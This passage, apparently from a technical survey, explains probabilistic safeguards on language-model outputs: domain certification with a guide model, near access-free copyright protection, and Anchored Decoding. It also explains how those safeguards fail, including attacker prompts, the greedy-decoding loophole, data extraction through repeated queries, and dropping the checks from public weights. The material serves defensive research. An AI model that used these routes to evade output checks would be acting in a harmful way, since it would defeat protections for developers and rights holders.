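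The violation rate also depends on what the system does when a response fails the check. Suppose half of all responses fail, and 0.1% of all responses are violations that the check misses. If the system replaces failed responses with a refusal, users see a violation 0.1% of the time. If it keeps drawing until a response passes, the rate doubles to 0.2%, because every response users see then comes from the half that pass, which contains all the missed violations.

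Like the refusal gate, a check protects only while it stays in place, and anyone who runs public weights can leave it out.

### Limiting off-topic responses for every prompt

Some checks use probabilities instead of judging the content. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that keeps a chatbot on a topic, such as medicine, whatever prompt an attacker writes. It combines a general model with a small guide model trained only on text about the topic. The guide model isn't given the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to influence it.

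Let L(y | x) be the probability of response y under the general model, G(y) its probability under the guide, and N its length in tokens. The system draws a response and accepts it if

log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where the developer chooses k. If it rejects the response, it tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer. The probability that it returns y is then at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y).

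The system accepts a response y only if its probability under the general model is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The system has at most T chances to draw y, so the bound includes a factor of T. The prompt doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds for all prompts.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and a response has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token an average probability of one in 1,000, as it might for off-topic text, the bound is about 10⁻³⁰. If the average is one in 20, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the response.

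The check makes ordinary attacks counterproductive. If an attacker tells the general model to repeat an off-topic sentence, the sentence becomes more probable under that model and the system rejects it. To get the sentence accepted, the attacker needs a prompt that makes the general model unlikely to write it.

The bound holds for every prompt, but only if L is calculated under the decoding rule the system uses. Suppose the most likely token at each of 20 steps has a probability of 25% under the general model and 1% under the guide. The ratio per token is 25, below the limit of 32 when k is 5, so the response passes. The bound on its probability is about one in eight billion, yet a system that used greedy decoding would return it every time. Calculating L under greedy decoding would fix this, because L would be 1 and the system would reject the response.

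Emde and colleagues used temperature 1 without top-k truncation in their three main experiments, on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With the rejection threshold k set to reject 10% of on-topic responses, 95% of the off-topic responses had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

Stricter bounds make the system less useful. The general model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. When Emde and colleagues also required the system to accept the reference answer, the score fell to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

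Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the rate of wrongly rejected medical answers for most settings, but it also made the bound five times as high. Near temperature 0, retries wouldn't help because each would give almost the same response. A user's own retries also raise the bound, making it 1,000 times as high for someone who sends 1,000 prompts.

Emde and colleagues suggest that a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. But the bound applies to each response separately. If a million off-topic responses each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, an average of one draw in a thousand would produce one of them. Adding up the bounds over all off-topic text is intractable, so they report the highest bound in a test set.

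The guide also captures meaning only to a limited extent. A guide for a tax chatbot doesn't receive the question, so it can't separate a case where "once a year" is a reasonable answer about tax reports from one where it is terrible advice about how often to shower.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Domain certification adapts an earlier method for copyright. Vyas and colleagues define a model as k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and protected work C,

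P(response | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(response | x),

for every response, where P_safe comes from a model trained without C. Adding up over all responses that are too similar to C limits the chance of copying to 2ᵏ times the safe model's chance. This is the density-ratio argument again, with a safe model in place of the raw distribution.

One method avoids training a separate safe model for every protected work. It splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any protected work, one of the two models was therefore trained without it. The combined system gives each response the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

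Suppose each model copies a different protected work half the time and writes the same ordinary text the other half. Each work has zero probability under the other model, so the combined system never copies either. Every ordinary response becomes twice as likely, so k is 1.

Another version draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any response whose density ratio with either safe model is too high. Vyas and colleagues tested it on an image model that had memorized two pictures. The method rejected 3.5% of images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. They set the threshold at 500 bits, which allows a ratio of up to 2⁵⁰⁰. They estimate that a safe model would produce a given picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even multiplied by 2⁵⁰⁰ the probability would be negligible.

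The guarantee applies to the procedure that combines the models, and Vyas and colleagues say it covers outputs, not weights. In the two-work example, someone who ran only one of the models would get that model's protected work half the time.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply the idea one token at a time. They pair an ordinary model with a safe one trained on openly licensed text. They choose each token's distribution to be as close as possible to the ordinary model's while keeping its divergence from the safe model's within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the starting budget is smaller for prompts that the ordinary model seems to have memorized.

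On excerpts from 16 novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the ordinary and safe models. With Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation took 1.1 times as long. The budget adds up over the response, so a longer length limit permits more total divergence.

The main guarantee limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, which is much weaker than limiting the ratio itself. Suppose the safe model would copy a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ and the total budget is 20 nats, or 0.1 per token for 200 tokens. If the logarithm could never exceed 20, the chance of copying would be at most about 5 × 10⁻¹³. If only the average is limited to 20, the chance could be as high as 43%, because other responses can bring the average down. He and colleagues also prove a version that limits the largest ratio.

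### How users can still recover protected works

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still reproduce training data word for word. One problem is that k can depend on the prompt. Suppose a system combines two models, and a prompt describes the ideas in a protected work. One model is badly designed, was trained on the work, and always outputs it in response to this prompt. The other gives the work a tiny but nonzero probability. The first model gives every other response zero probability, so after rescaling, the combined system always outputs the work. The formula still holds, but k is so large that the limit on copying is 100%.

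Even a small, fixed k doesn't protect against repeated queries. Suppose a safe model answers each query with a fair coin flip, while the real model slightly favors the answer that matches a hidden bit of its training data. With k = 0.1, the real model can give the matching answer 53.6% of the time, so about 1,000 queries reveal the bit with 99% confidence. Cohen proves that a user can recover an entire dataset from a model built to leak this way. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its guarantee covers the weights, and therefore any number of queries.

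Cohen also reviews earlier objections. One attack used repeated attempts to make a protected image model produce copies, though its version of the protection differed from the original. Some legal scholars argue that the definition is based on a misreading of the law, since someone who copies a work isn't excused just because they could have copied it from somewhere else. Another difficulty is that quotations and adaptations can put the same protected text in many documents, so a supposedly safe model may have been trained on it.

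No method can stop a user who is determined to copy, for example by pasting in the protected text. Cohen therefore proposes protecting only users who would be unlikely to copy in a "clean room", with a model trained without the work. If the developer uses differential privacy and no protected work contributes to more than one training item, such a user's risk of copying is at most about

(privacy factor) × (number of protected works) × (chance of copying in the clean room).

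With a privacy factor of 7.4 and 20,000 protected works, a clean-room chance of one in a billion gives a risk of about 0.015%, while a chance of one in a million gives about 15%. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve either chance, but nobody, including the user, can check this. Meeting the condition on training data also seems feasible only for tens of thousands of items, which is enough to fine-tune a model but far too few to train one from scratch.
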